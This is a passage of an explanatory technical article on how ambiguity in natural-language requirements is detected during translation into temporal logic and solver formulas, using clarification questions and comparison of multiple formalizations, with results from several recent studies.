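# Detecting ambiguous requirements with clarification questions and multiple formalizations

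## How unclear wording disappears when a requirement is turned into logic

A requirement is a sentence in ordinary language that states what a system, such as an aircraft, a medical device or a piece of software, must or must not do. Before a computer can check a design against a requirement, someone has to translate the requirement into a logical formula, a step called formalization. Specialists used to do this by hand, which is slow and error-prone. Language models can now do it too, which is called autoformalization. A sentence can have several reasonable meanings but a formula has exactly one, so whoever translates the requirement has to choose one. A language model usually does this without indicating that there was a choice.

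The requirement "If the pilot engages the manual brake, the system must disable the autopilot mode" doesn't say when the autopilot has to be off or for how long, though most people see no problem with it. It has at least three readings, or definite meanings it can reasonably have. The autopilot might have to be off at the moment the pilot engages the brake, in the next state (one step of the controller later), or for as long as the brake stays on.

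Linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system changes over time, can express all three. It treats time as a sequence of steps, and at each step every basic statement is either true or false. Three basic statements will do here: *press* is true at the step when the pilot engages the brake, *brake* is true from that step until the pilot releases it, and *auto* is true while the autopilot is on. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the readings are:

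1. Same moment: `G(press → ¬auto)`
2. Next state: `G(press → X ¬auto)`
3. As long as the brake stays on: `G(press → (¬auto W ¬brake))`

The operator G ("globally") means that what follows holds at every step, so the rule applies each time the pilot engages the brake, not only the first. X ("next") means that what follows holds one step later. W ("weak until") means that the condition on its left holds at least until the one on its right becomes true, and forever if that never happens. In the third formula, the autopilot stays off at least until the brake is off, and forever if the pilot never releases the brake.

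The formulas look much alike, but they differ on quite ordinary behaviour. In each of these runs the pilot engages the brake at step 1:

| What happens | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot off at step 1, on again at step 2, brake still on | allows | forbids | forbids |
| Autopilot still on at step 1, off from step 2 | forbids | allows | forbids |
| Autopilot off at steps 1 and 2, on again at step 3, brake still on | allows | allows | forbids |
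| Autopilot off at step 1; at step 2 the pilot releases the brake and the autopilot comes back on | allows | forbids | allows |

The third reading needs separate variables for *press* and *brake*. With *brake* alone, `G(brake → ¬auto)` keeps the autopilot off at every step when the brake is on, so the first and third readings become the same formula. Whoever chose the variables would have decided part of the requirement's meaning before anyone wrote a formula.

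### Ambiguity, vagueness and incompleteness

The brake requirement is ambiguous because it has two or more plausible readings. Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, which describes a feature of Amazon's AI coding tool, has a shorter example from business software. "Remove the record" can mean deleting the record, or hiding it from users while auditors can still see it.

A vague sentence leaves a needed value or boundary unstated, as "soon" and "high" do, whereas an ambiguous one has competing readings. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a signal that "should decrease", with no figure for how far. The requirement's author has to supply that number.

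A requirement is incomplete when it leaves some situations without any rule, which can happen even when each sentence is clear. Kiro's example is five criteria for deleting a property from a rental platform, none of which covers a property with active leases.

Researchers define these categories differently. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) treat vague wording as one cause of ambiguity, and at one point they call the category "Vague" in their instructions for producing ambiguous test cases. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use "underspecification" to mean leaving out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. A published figure for "ambiguous" prompts may therefore include both prompts with competing readings and prompts with missing values.

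### Formulas, solvers and witnesses

Formalizations can be compared only if they use the same variables, so they must all follow a schema, which is a fixed list of typed variables. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) gives a small schema for a medical device: *bolus_active* (true or false; a bolus is a single large dose), *volume* (a number, in millilitres) and *alarm_active* (true or false). The requirement that the alarm go off when a bolus is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL then becomes `(bolus_active ∧ volume > 400) → alarm_active`, where ∧ means "and".

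A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether any combination of values makes a formula of this kind true, and gives an example if one exists. Two formulas are equivalent if they are true in exactly the same situations. A solver can test this by searching for a witness, which is a situation that one formula allows and the other forbids. Suppose a second translation of the alarm requirement had `volume ≥ 400`. The witness would be an active bolus, a volume of exactly 400 mL and a silent alarm. Here the word "exceeds" is clear and the second formula is a mistake, but the solver would return the same kind of witness if the wording had been unclear, because it uses only the formulas.

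For temporal formulas, a witness is a whole run of the system rather than a single state. Every row of the autopilot table is a witness for at least one pair of readings.

Requirements for physical machines often involve real durations and measured quantities. Engineers write these requirements in signal temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the temporal operators and builds its basic statements from numerical comparisons. For example, the formula `G[0,30](x2 < 0.5)` requires the signal x2 to stay below 0.5 for the next 30 seconds.

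### Why a single formula hides the problem

A formula does not show the readings of the requirement that it excludes. Each of the three autopilot formulas is well formed, precise and satisfiable, so a solver will accept any of them. An engineer who sees only the first formula has no particular reason to think of the third.

Later checks do not catch a wrong reading, because they start from the formula. Suppose a controller switches the autopilot off at the step when the pilot engages the brake and on again one step later. It satisfies the first formula, and a verifier could prove that it always will. The proof would be valid but useless to an author who meant the third reading. Hall and Eiers warn that, for medical devices, verification can succeed against the wrong specification if the model silently picks one of several readings.

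*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same gap with sorting. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, but the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification. The paper's benchmark includes 182 defective pairs of requirement and specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. All 182 pass verification by design, because the underlying collection was built to contain defects that the verifier would miss. The result shows that a proof does not protect against this kind of error, but it does not show how often the error occurs in practice.

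Even after a careful dialogue, a formula can misstate the requirement, and the error is easy to miss because the formula looks finished. Fang and colleagues work through a requirement that, if signal x1 exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x2 must decrease "for the next 30 seconds". The user specifies a decrease of 0.5 and explains that the 30 seconds start when x1 first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is `F[10,150](x1 > 0.2) → G[0,30](x2 < 0.5)`, where F ("finally") means "at some time in the interval". Taken strictly, this formula starts the 30 seconds at time zero instead of when x1 first exceeds 0.2, and it requires x2 to be below 0.5 instead of to decrease by 0.5.

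### What unclear wording costs

Most measurements of the damage from unclear wording come from code generation and chatbot prompts, where the output is a program or text rather than a formula. They are still informative about formalization because the mechanism is similar. In each case, a model receives an unclear instruction and has to produce something definite.

Larbi and colleagues took two standard sets of small Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and had GPT-4 write ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of each description. Five researchers checked the rewrites, and the team corrected those that failed. Seven models then wrote programs from the descriptions, and each program had to pass the original task's tests. On HumanEval, GPT-4's first attempt passed for 73.8% of the original descriptions, 45.1% of the incomplete ones, 34.8% of the ambiguous ones and 6.7% of the contradictory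 ones. The paper summarizes the loss as 20 to 40 percentage points, but the losses in its tables range from about 12 to 78. In one example, the rewrite describes a triangular prism as a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the resulting program computes the area of a triangle and ignores the stretching.

These programs mostly ran. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran but gave wrong results rose from 24% on the original HumanEval descriptions to 65% on the ambiguous ones. Some of them may well implement a defensible reading and count as wrong only because the tests encode a different one. They still count as failures here, because the concern is a working program that implements the wrong reading. Larbi and colleagues also asked the models to tell clear descriptions from unclear ones. The best score was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ambiguity was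 the hardest defect for most models to identify.

These models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ambiguous versions of the MBPP tasks, and its first-attempt pass rate fell from 79.7% to 44.0%. On underspecified HumanEval tasks it fell only 5 points, which they attribute to the sample inputs and outputs in those descriptions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, gave more recent models 100 tasks based on paid freelance software jobs, each starting from an incomplete request. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of them without asking anything, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% with the full requirements from the start. Questions therefore recovered well over half of the loss, though part of that loss probably came from missing technical details, such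 as how the tests would call the program, rather than misunderstood intentions.

Yang and colleagues measured how often outputs meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and wrote prompts that stated some and omitted others. In 41.1% of cases, the output met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements but 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. The low share for conditional requirements is discouraging for safety, where most requirements have the form "if this happens, do that".

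A model's correct guess about an unstated requirement may also not last. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts to a newer version of the same model, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points of accuracy, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. An unstated requirement can be met for months and then fail after an update, without anyone connecting the two. Writing down every requirement is not enough either, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew, with losses of up to 19%.

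### Two ways to catch it

One approach is to have a model look for unclear wording and ask the user about it before the requirement is translated into logic. ClarifySTL, built by Fang and colleagues, does this in two stages. In the first, a detector looks for missing times, numbers and conditions. If it finds one, the system asks the user a clarification question, whose answer selects or supplies the intended reading, and a model revises the requirement to include the answer. In the second stage, another detector looks for ambiguity, and the system again asks the user and revises the requirement. To work out what to ask at this stage, the system drafts several candidate formulas, translates them back into ordinary language (back-translation) and compares the results with the original sentence. Both stages repeat until the detectors find nothing more, and then a model writes the final formula.

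The other approach is a disagreement check, which has the model formalize the same requirement several times and tests whether the results are equivalent. It does not rely on a model's opinion of the wording. Kiro uses the fact that language models give varying answers to the same request. If some translations of "remove the record" delete it and others only hide it, a solver can show that the formulas differ, and Kiro turns the difference into a question with two possible answers. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) gets its alternatives from grammar instead of repeated sampling. Its parser keeps several analyses of a sentence's structure and returns a list of candidate formulas with plausibility scores.

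Either approach can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm by flagging a requirement whose wording is clear to its readers, and the user then has to answer a pointless question. It can also miss an ambiguity by treating as clear a requirement that competent readers would interpret in different ways, which leaves the user no better off than with a single formula.

Neither approach can determine which reading is right, because that depends on what the requirement's author meant. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the meaning of a requirement, even an ambiguous one, as the set of behaviours its author intends. A formula is correct if it allows exactly that set. A program can compare two formulas because it has both of them, but only the author knows the intended set. For the brake requirement, a program can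 establish that the first and third formulas differ when the autopilot comes back on at step 2. The author must decide whether that behaviour is acceptable, and can pick a formula, correct one, or admit to never having thought about step 2. Kiro lets users have a language model answer its questions, but the model's answer is another guess about what the author meant.

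## Asking a language model to flag unclear wording

The simplest way to find unclear wording is to give a language model the requirement, a definition of ambiguity and a few worked examples, then ask which words are unclear and what to ask about them. Nair and Anish (2026) print such a prompt in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*. It defines an ambiguous term as a word or phrase that stakeholders could reasonably interpret in more than one way, and it tells the model to ignore proper nouns, named interfaces, technical standards and implementation details. In one of its six examples, the requirement is "The system shall generate regular reports for users", and the expected answer picks out "regular" (daily or weekly?) and "reports" (performance figures or error logs?). Another example has no unclear wording, so the expected answer is an empty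 list.

Strictly, "regular" is vague rather than ambiguous, but mixing the two does little harm here if the user gets a sensible question either way.

Whoever sets up the check must decide how many examples to include. Fang and colleagues, who built ClarifySTL, tried several numbers and got the best results with three. In *Requirements Ambiguity Detection and Explanation with LLMs*, Bashir, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) used three sets of industrial requirements and found that ten relevant examples improved classification by an average of 20.2% compared with none. With thousands of labelled examples, a team can train a dedicated detector instead of prompting a general model. The team must also decide whether the model sees one sentence or the whole document, and whether it must say if the wording is ambiguous or can proceed with the task without doing so.

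### A trained detector against prompted models

Fang and colleagues needed requirements with known defects, so they built a test collection, AmbiEval, by making clear requirements unclear. They started from two existing sets of requirements paired with formulas in signal temporal logic, and GPT-4o rewrote the requirements following fixed procedures. To create vagueness, it removed or blurred a time, a number or a condition, so "speed exceeds 50" became "speed is high". To create ambiguity, it either replaced a signal's name with a pronoun or general phrase, or reworded the sentence so that it had two plausible translations. For example, one original required x2 to stay below 0.5 within 30 seconds after x1 exceeds 0.2. The rewrite opens with "within the next 30 seconds", which could start now or when x1 exceeds 0.2. Two annotators with experience of the logic confirmed that each ambiguous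 rewrite had more than one plausible translation.

The result was 6,000 items for vagueness and 3,200 for ambiguity, of which Fang and colleagues kept 600 and 400 for testing. They used the rest to train two detectors, both based on LLaMA 3-8B, a small open model. For vagueness they continued the model's training until it could name the type of missing information. For ambiguity they left the model as it was and trained a small network on top of it, which turns each sentence x into a list of numbers E(x). Training compares three encodings: the sentence x, a second encoding x⁺ of the same sentence made with different random parts of the network switched off, and a sentence x⁻ from the opposite class. It minimizes

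`L = max(‖E(x) − E(x⁺)‖ − ‖E(x) − E(x⁻)‖ + 1, 0)`

This quantity is zero when x is closer to x⁺ than to x⁻ by at least 1. Minimizing it therefore moves ambiguous and clear sentences apart, so a simple classifier can separate them.

The competitors were five general models, each prompted with three examples, and three computer science students who had received basic training in the logic. Accuracy on AmbiEval, in per cent, was as follows:

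| | Vagueness | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.8 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.1 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | 63.4 | 54.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67.1 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 | 51.2 |
| Three students | 79.3 | 72.0 |
| Trained detector | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Every ambiguous sentence in AmbiEval has a clear counterpart, so guessing should score about 50%. The prompted models did little better than guessing on ambiguity, and GPT-4o-mini did worse. They were better at detecting vagueness, probably because a missing number is easy to see. Nothing is visibly missing from "within the next 30 seconds", so a reader notices the ambiguity only by thinking of the second point from which the 30 seconds could be counted.

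Missed defects also made the final formulas less accurate. When Fang and colleagues replaced the trained ambiguity detector with a prompt, the share of symbols that matched the reference formula fell from 67.1% to 56.8%. The prompted version found fewer defects, so it stopped asking questions too early.

The gap between 93% and 55% still overstates what training achieves. The detector was trained on 2,800 items from the same source, which GPT-4o had altered using the same two recipes, so it may partly have learned how GPT-4o writes an ambiguous sentence. Fang and colleagues also tested it on defective requirements that they found in the held-out parts of the two original sets, where it scored 92.5% and 91.2%. These results weaken the objection but don't eliminate it, because templates generated the first set and language models wrote most of the second, so the test items were still the kind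 of prose the detector had trained on. None of the test material came from a working engineering project.

Some of the labels are debatable too. To illustrate the pronoun recipe, the paper changes "x1 exceeds 0.2 and x1 stays high" to "x1 exceeds 0.2 and it stays high". Most readers would take "it" to mean x1, but a model that called the sentence clear would be marked wrong. The students' 72% may reflect such labels as well as the difficulty of the task.

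The prompted models are also several generations old, and a current one might do much better with the same three examples. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a few thousand examples of one style of defect can make a small, inexpensive model very good at finding defects of that style. This could be useful to a company that writes thousands of similar requirements.

### Using the rest of the document

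Nair and Anish study pragmatic ambiguity, in which people understand a requirement differently because they know different things. Their example is a system that must provide "real-time" analytics on server performance. An administrator may expect an update every minute, a software engineer may expect millisecond precision, and a manager would be content with hourly or daily figures.

Their system starts with the prompt described above. For each question the model generates, the system searches the rest of the specification and uses the model to check whether the passages it finds answer it. If every question is answered, the system treats the requirement as clear. If not, it looks for answers in three collections of Wikipedia articles that represent the knowledge of a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. For one of the test documents, these collections held 99, 5,385 and 31,774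 articles. The system takes three passages from each collection and looks for a set of three, one from each, that are all close in meaning. If there is no such set, it flags the requirement.

Adding Wikipedia articles is a crude substitute for expertise, but Nair and Anish say they want only relative differences in knowledge. They tested the system on two public specifications from American transport departments, one for a road weather system (140 requirements) and one for processing data from vehicles (148). Two experts marked 37 and 39 requirements as pragmatically ambiguous. The experts agreed closely, but both had seen interpretations written by GPT-4, which may have influenced them in the same direction. Nair and Anish used 60% of the data to set the similarity threshold and the other 40% for testing.

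The best recall was 0.75 on the weather document, with GPT-4o-mini, and 0.76 on the other document, where the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did equally well. Recall here is the average of the share of ambiguous requirements that the system flagged and the share of clear ones that it passed, whereas it usually means only the first share. A system that flagged everything would therefore score 0.5. Each test had only about 15 ambiguous requirements, so flagging one more or one fewer of them would change the score by about 0.03.

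The system wrongly flagged a requirement to publish data in "the TMS interface format", because the definition of that format was in an external document. It also flagged the word "cached", which neither expert found unclear. One requirement it missed was to derive the severity of potholes from vehicle data. The first prompt identified no unclear term in it, so the later steps never examined it. In another case, the model correctly flagged "data submission errors", but the Wikipedia passages were all vague in similar ways, and the system wrongly treated their similarity as agreement. Searching the document can remove false alarms when the document contains the answer, but it can't recover a term that the first prompt didn't identify.

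Nair and Anish also had models rewrite the ambiguous requirements without asking anyone what they meant. One model turned the "measures of effectiveness" of the vehicle-data system into measures of daylight, with thresholds in lux. An analyst would catch that mistake at once, but a wrong yet plausible traffic measure would be harder to spot.

Bashir and colleagues come closer to industrial practice and also had models explain their flags. Eight industry experts rated the output an average of 3.84 out of 5 for naturalness, adequacy, usefulness and relevance. These ratings suggest that engineers would find such explanations worth reading, but they are weaker evidence that the flags are right, because a model can write a fluent explanation of a problem that no reader would have.

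### When the model is free not to ask

In all these tests the model had to say whether the wording was unclear. An ordinary assistant can also ignore unclear wording and do the task. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models ask when they have that choice. The benchmark contains 419 programming problems. Annotators deleted one to three pieces of necessary information from each problem and, for each deletion, wrote the question that would recover it. The model had to return either finished code or exactly one question, and it could ask questions for up to six rounds. If its question matched one on the list, it received the deleted information. Otherwise it was told that there was no ambiguity on that point.

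The main score rewards a model for asking the listed questions early. Let n be the number of rounds in which the model asks something and K the number of listed questions. Let hᵢ be 1 if round i contains a listed question that the model has not yet asked, and 0 otherwise. The score is then

`TKQR = [Σ hᵢ / log₂(i+1), for i = 1 … n] ÷ [Σ 1 / log₂(i+1), for i = 1 … min(n, K)]`

A model that finds the only listed question in its second round scores 1/log₂3, or about 0.63. The denominator counts no more rounds than the model used, which inflates the scores of models that stop early. For example, a model that asks one of three listed questions and then stops gets a perfect 1.

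The scores were still low. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of programs that passed the original tests, first when the model started with the damaged problem and could ask questions, then when it had the full problem.

| Model | Questions per problem | TKQR | Passed, could ask | Passed, full problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
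| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 34.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1 | 50.0 |

The problems needed 1.65 questions on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, so it usually started coding straight away, and it asked slightly fewer when it could reason at length first. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than it needed to, but many were not about what needed clarifying. Programming skill did not predict skill at asking questions. GPT-5 wrote the best code but ranked in the middle for asking questions.

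Results also varied with the type of gap. Three models asked about every missing rule on numerical precision and about two thirds of the missing units, although such round figures suggest there were few cases of either. No model asked about more than 17% of the gaps concerning what belongs in a collection, or more than 12.5% of those concerning how to compare items. Of the five models that answered without extended reasoning, three found none of the gaps about the order of events, which is the type of gap in the brake requirement. This is a problem for anyone translating into temporal logic, whose formulas mostly express order and timing.

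Problems with several gaps were even harder. With two gaps, the best model asked both listed questions in 8% of cases, and with three gaps, almost no model ever asked all the listed questions.

However, the benchmark counts some unasked questions as misses when the models had no need to ask. The paper prints three failures in detail, and in two of them the deleted words were redundant. One problem begins with a stack of 100 cards and allows at most 100 operations, so the deleted assurance that the stack is never empty follows from what remains. In the other, the annotators removed an example of a shortest palindrome but left the instruction to find a shortest palindrome. The models' programs were wrong in both cases, but not because the models failed to ask for missing information. If many of the 419 problems are like this, the scores understate how good the models are at asking. The benchmark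 also can't measure false alarms, because it treats every problem as having a gap.

Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. *FinInteract* (2026) includes a test of seven recent models, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, on ambiguous questions about finance. For six of the seven, accuracy stayed flat or fell when interaction with a simulated user was added to ordinary search. The test used only 50 questions in each condition, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. Noticing the ambiguity may not have been the main obstacle, since GPT-4o asked about the right category of ambiguity 94% of the time and still gained nothing from the exchange.

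Models do much better when their task is to find things out. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, reconstructed a real project to build a system that turns questions into database queries. A simulated customer opened with an incomplete request, and 15 models had to draw out the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 81.7% of the withheld requirements, GPT-6.1 Sol 75.2%, and the best open-weight model 49.4%. Another model judged which requirements had been recovered, and human auditors agreed with only 70.6% of its decisions, so differences of a few points mean little. The task also differs from flagging an unclear sentence, because the models were given the job of finding missing information from the start.

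Liu and colleagues varied how much the customer disclosed at the start, but every version left out the same 14 facts. The Claude models drew out 71.4% of these facts after the vaguest opening and only 53.6% after the most detailed one. The models seem to ask less about what is missing when a request looks complete.

### Why a model's verdict is weak evidence

If models ask too few questions when they are free to carry on without asking, the obvious remedy is to make them judge whether each requirement is ambiguous. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*. They had a model rewrite descriptions of short programming tasks in four ways, one for each of four types of ambiguity. People checked 1,312 of the rewrites individually. The researchers then asked five models whether each original and each rewrite was ambiguous.

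Claude 3.5 recognized between 94% and 100% of the ambiguous versions, depending on the type and the source of the task, but its precision, the share of flags that are correct, was about 50%. A program that flagged everything would have a precision of exactly 50%, because the comparison pairs each ambiguous version with its original. The published figures imply that, on the tasks taken from HumanEval, Claude 3.5 flagged about 94% of the clear originals and GPT-4 about 64%. If GPT-4 performed the same way on the road weather specification, which has 37 ambiguous requirements and 103 clear ones, it would produce about 28 correct flags and 66 false alarms, and few engineers would read them all.

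Those figures probably understate the models' accuracy. Yang, Hu and colleagues removed the sample inputs and outputs from the originals but still treated them as clear, so some of the flags counted as false alarms may be correct. The models date from 2023 and 2024. But *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which had off-the-shelf models assess the quality of requirements, also reports a precision of around 0.50 for ambiguity flags, or roughly one needless question for every useful one.

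The two failures, flagging nearly everything and asking almost nothing, can occur in the same model. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave models ambiguous and clear questions under different instructions. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, the models often recognized that it was. When simply told to answer, they overwhelmingly did so, and they asked for clarification even less often when they had retrieved documents. Whether a model flags a problem therefore depends heavily on the instruction, so a verdict of "ambiguous" or "clear" alone doesn't show how much the requirement's wording contributed to it.

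A verdict of "clear" is especially open to doubt, because a model has to think of a second reading to see that the brake requirement is ambiguous. If it doesn't think of one while translating the sentence, there is no strong reason to expect it to do so while judging the sentence, and the translation and the verdict would then rest on the same single reading. A verdict of "ambiguous" is easier to check, provided that the model also lists the unclear words and the competing readings, since the requirement's author can agree or disagree with them.

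The models in the study by Yang, Hu and colleagues often recognized an ambiguity without giving the possible readings. On BigCodeBench tasks where the grammar of a sentence allowed two meanings, Claude 3.5 reported an ambiguity without locating it in 73.2% of cases and offered plausible readings or options in only 17.1%. Models did better when the meaning of a phrase was unclear, giving readings or options for an average of 47% of the ambiguities of this type that they recognized. For example, one task was to shift the digits of a number "in a direction". GPT-4 correctly pointed out that the direction was missing but didn't list the alternatives.

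Having the model write out candidate translations before it classifies a requirement may reduce the false alarms. ClarifySTL does this when it prepares a question about an ambiguity, and Fang and colleagues ran that stage on 50 clear requirements. GPT-4o generated no questions. It correctly classified 48 requirements and gave unusable outputs for the other two, although it had done little better than chance when it classified the sentences directly. The test included no ambiguous requirements, so it doesn't show how many the comparison would miss.

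## Generating several formalizations and testing whether they are equivalent

A disagreement check compares several formalizations of a requirement instead of asking a model to judge the wording. The technique began as a way to improve translations, not to find fault with the text. In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) had language models translate mathematics problems into the language of Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. One problem involved the product of 0.666… and 6. Two of GPT-4's four attempts correctly used 2/3, and the others used 0.66 and 0.6666. The researchers generated ten translations of each problem, had automated provers group the equivalent ones, and chose from the largest group. Compared with letting GPT-4 rank the ten, this raised the share of correct translations from 37.5% to 42.0%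 on one set of problems and from 32.9% to 41.1% on another.

Li, Wu and colleagues treated the minority translations as errors, which is reasonable for mathematics problems because they normally have one meaning. But the minority translation of a requirement may be the one its author meant, and a vote would discard it. Hall and Eiers also compared translations, but in VERIMED, their system for auditing medical-device requirements, they treat disagreement as a sign that the wording needs attention.

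### The procedure

1. Fix the schema and the domain constraints, written C. These are background facts that hold independently of the requirement, for example that a flow rate is never negative.
2. Give the model the schema and the requirement and ask for a formula. Do this N times in separate calls, so that no answer influences another.
3. Discard any output that the solver can't read or that uses a variable outside the schema, or send it back for repair.
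4. For each pair of remaining formulas A and B, have the solver test whether `C ∧ A ∧ ¬B` can hold and whether `C ∧ B ∧ ¬A` can hold. If neither can, A and B are equivalent.
5. Put equivalent formulas in the same group. If there is more than one group, flag the requirement.
6. Keep the witnesses from step 4, with a note of which formula allows each one.

VERIMED puts a schema of 85 variables into every prompt, so all the formulas use the same names, which makes them easier to compare. Li, Wu and colleagues had no schema, so their program first had to work out which variable in one formula corresponded to which in the other. With ten variables in each formula, there are more than three million ways to match them, so the program needed shortcuts.

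The domain constraints, C, remove differences that could never matter. Suppose one formula applies a rule when the flow is from 0 to 200 mL/min inclusive, and another applies it whenever the flow is at most 200. They differ at −10 mL/min, but C excludes negative flows, so the solver correctly treats them as equivalent. A mistake in C can also hide differences that do matter. If C wrongly excluded a flow of exactly 200, the solver would miss any disagreement about that value. If C contradicted itself, no values would satisfy it, and the solver would treat every pair of formulas as equivalent.

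If one reading is harder to write as a formula, its translations will fail more often, and discarding them in step 3 makes the remaining translations seem to agree more than they should. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) return the error message to the model and ask it to repair the formula, which should lose fewer candidates.

A candidate that crashes on some inputs can still be useful. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives five translations of a rule about inserting an item into a Java list. One has an extra parenthesis and doesn't compile, so the paper's system, Monty, discards it. Another crashes when the inserted item is null, Java's marker for "no object". Monty keeps that one and uses the null case to ask the user which formula is right. In the experiments, a program that knew the correct answer stood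 in for the user.

Solver failures also need careful handling. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) excludes candidates that exceed the solver's limits or for which it returns "unknown". This is rarely a problem for VERIMED, because its formulas combine true-or-false variables with simple linear arithmetic, which a solver can in principle always decide. In richer languages, a solver may fail to prove that two equivalent formulas are equivalent. When the aim is to pick the best translation, this only splits a group of equivalent formulas. In a disagreement check, counting the failed proof as a disagreement would raise a false alarm, so it is safer to flag a requirement only when the solver has produced a witness.

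Formulas that can never be true also need to be removed before the comparison. As Singh and colleagues point out, any two of them are equivalent, so two unrelated errors could look like agreement. The same goes for formulas that are always true.

Checking equivalence takes little computing compared with calling the model. Comparing every pair among five formulas takes twenty solver queries, two for each of the ten pairs. If A is equivalent to B and B to D, then A is equivalent to D, so a program can compare each new formula with just one member of each existing group. Five equivalent formulas then need only four comparisons. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes equivalence checks for mathematics that run on ordinary processors and need little enough computing to be used on 1,000 samples per statement.

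### Three formulas for one temperature range

A hemodialysis machine cleans the blood of a patient whose kidneys have failed, using a fluid called dialysate. One of the requirements that Hall and Eiers tested is that the dialysate temperature must be "within 33 to 40°C". They illustrate their method with three formulas for it, where *t* is the temperature:

- R1: `33 < t ∧ t < 40`
- R2: `33 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 40`
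- R3: `33 < t ∧ t ≤ 40`

R1 excludes both endpoints, R2 includes both, and R3 includes only 40. The solver's results for each pair are:

| Pair | Allowed by the first, forbidden by the second | Allowed by the second, forbidden by the first |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | nothing | 33 °C, 40 °C |
| R1 and R3 | nothing | 40 °C |
| R2 and R3 | 33 °C | nothing |

Each pair has an empty cell because one of the formulas is stricter than the other. The procedure tests both directions because a program that tested only whether R1 could hold while R2 failed would find no witness and wrongly conclude that the two were equivalent. Both cells can also be filled. For example, a fourth formula, `33 ≤ t ∧ t < 40`, allows 33 °C, which R3 forbids, and forbids 40 °C, which R3 allows.

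A solver normally returns one witness per query. For R1 and R2, it might report only 33 °C, and an engineer might then resolve the ambiguity at the lower endpoint but leave the one at the upper endpoint unresolved. To find the other witness, the program has to repeat the query with 33 °C excluded.

The endpoints matter because people tend to set machines to round numbers, which makes a setting of exactly 40 °C quite likely.

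### Satisfiable formulas need not be equivalent

All three formulas are true at 37 °C, so each is satisfiable, but they would have to agree at every temperature to be equivalent.

The difference can be much larger than an endpoint. Singh and colleagues show that reversing a comparison from "greater than" to "less than" can leave a formula satisfiable. Of the 950 machine translations of 197 problems they examined, 260 got the same verdict from the solver as the reference formula without being equivalent to it. They also prove that no score based only on the verdict can do better than chance at separating such a translation from a correct one, because both get the same verdict and therefore the same score.

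Hall and Eiers ran a similar test on requirements. They wrote a faulty version of each of their 64 hemodialysis requirements and put the faulty versions into the full set one at a time. For example, one original requires the machine to disconnect its filter from the dialysate flow and sound an alarm when the dialysate falls below 33 °C, and its faulty version requires the opposite. Every altered set was still satisfiable, but the two-way test distinguished 63 of the 64 faulty requirements from their originals.

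The schema couldn't express any difference that the remaining fault made. The solver can miss ambiguity for the same reason, because it can't compare readings that the schema can't express. VERIMED's schema describes only the machine's current state, so it can only approximate a requirement that a pump "stops and remains stopped". It couldn't represent all three readings of the brake requirement, and five samples might agree on it for that reason alone.

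For temporal formulas, automata can replace the solver. Saha and colleagues turn each formula into a finite automaton, a network of states that accepts exactly the runs the formula allows. For each formula, their program then builds two more automata. One accepts the runs that only this formula allows, and the other accepts the runs that it forbids but at least one other formula allows. Any run that either of them accepts is a witness. If neither accepts any runs, whichever formula they were built for, all the formulas are equivalent. For example, the automaton for runs that only the first of the three brake formulas allows would accept a run in which the autopilot comes back on at step 2 while the brake is still on.

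### How many samples

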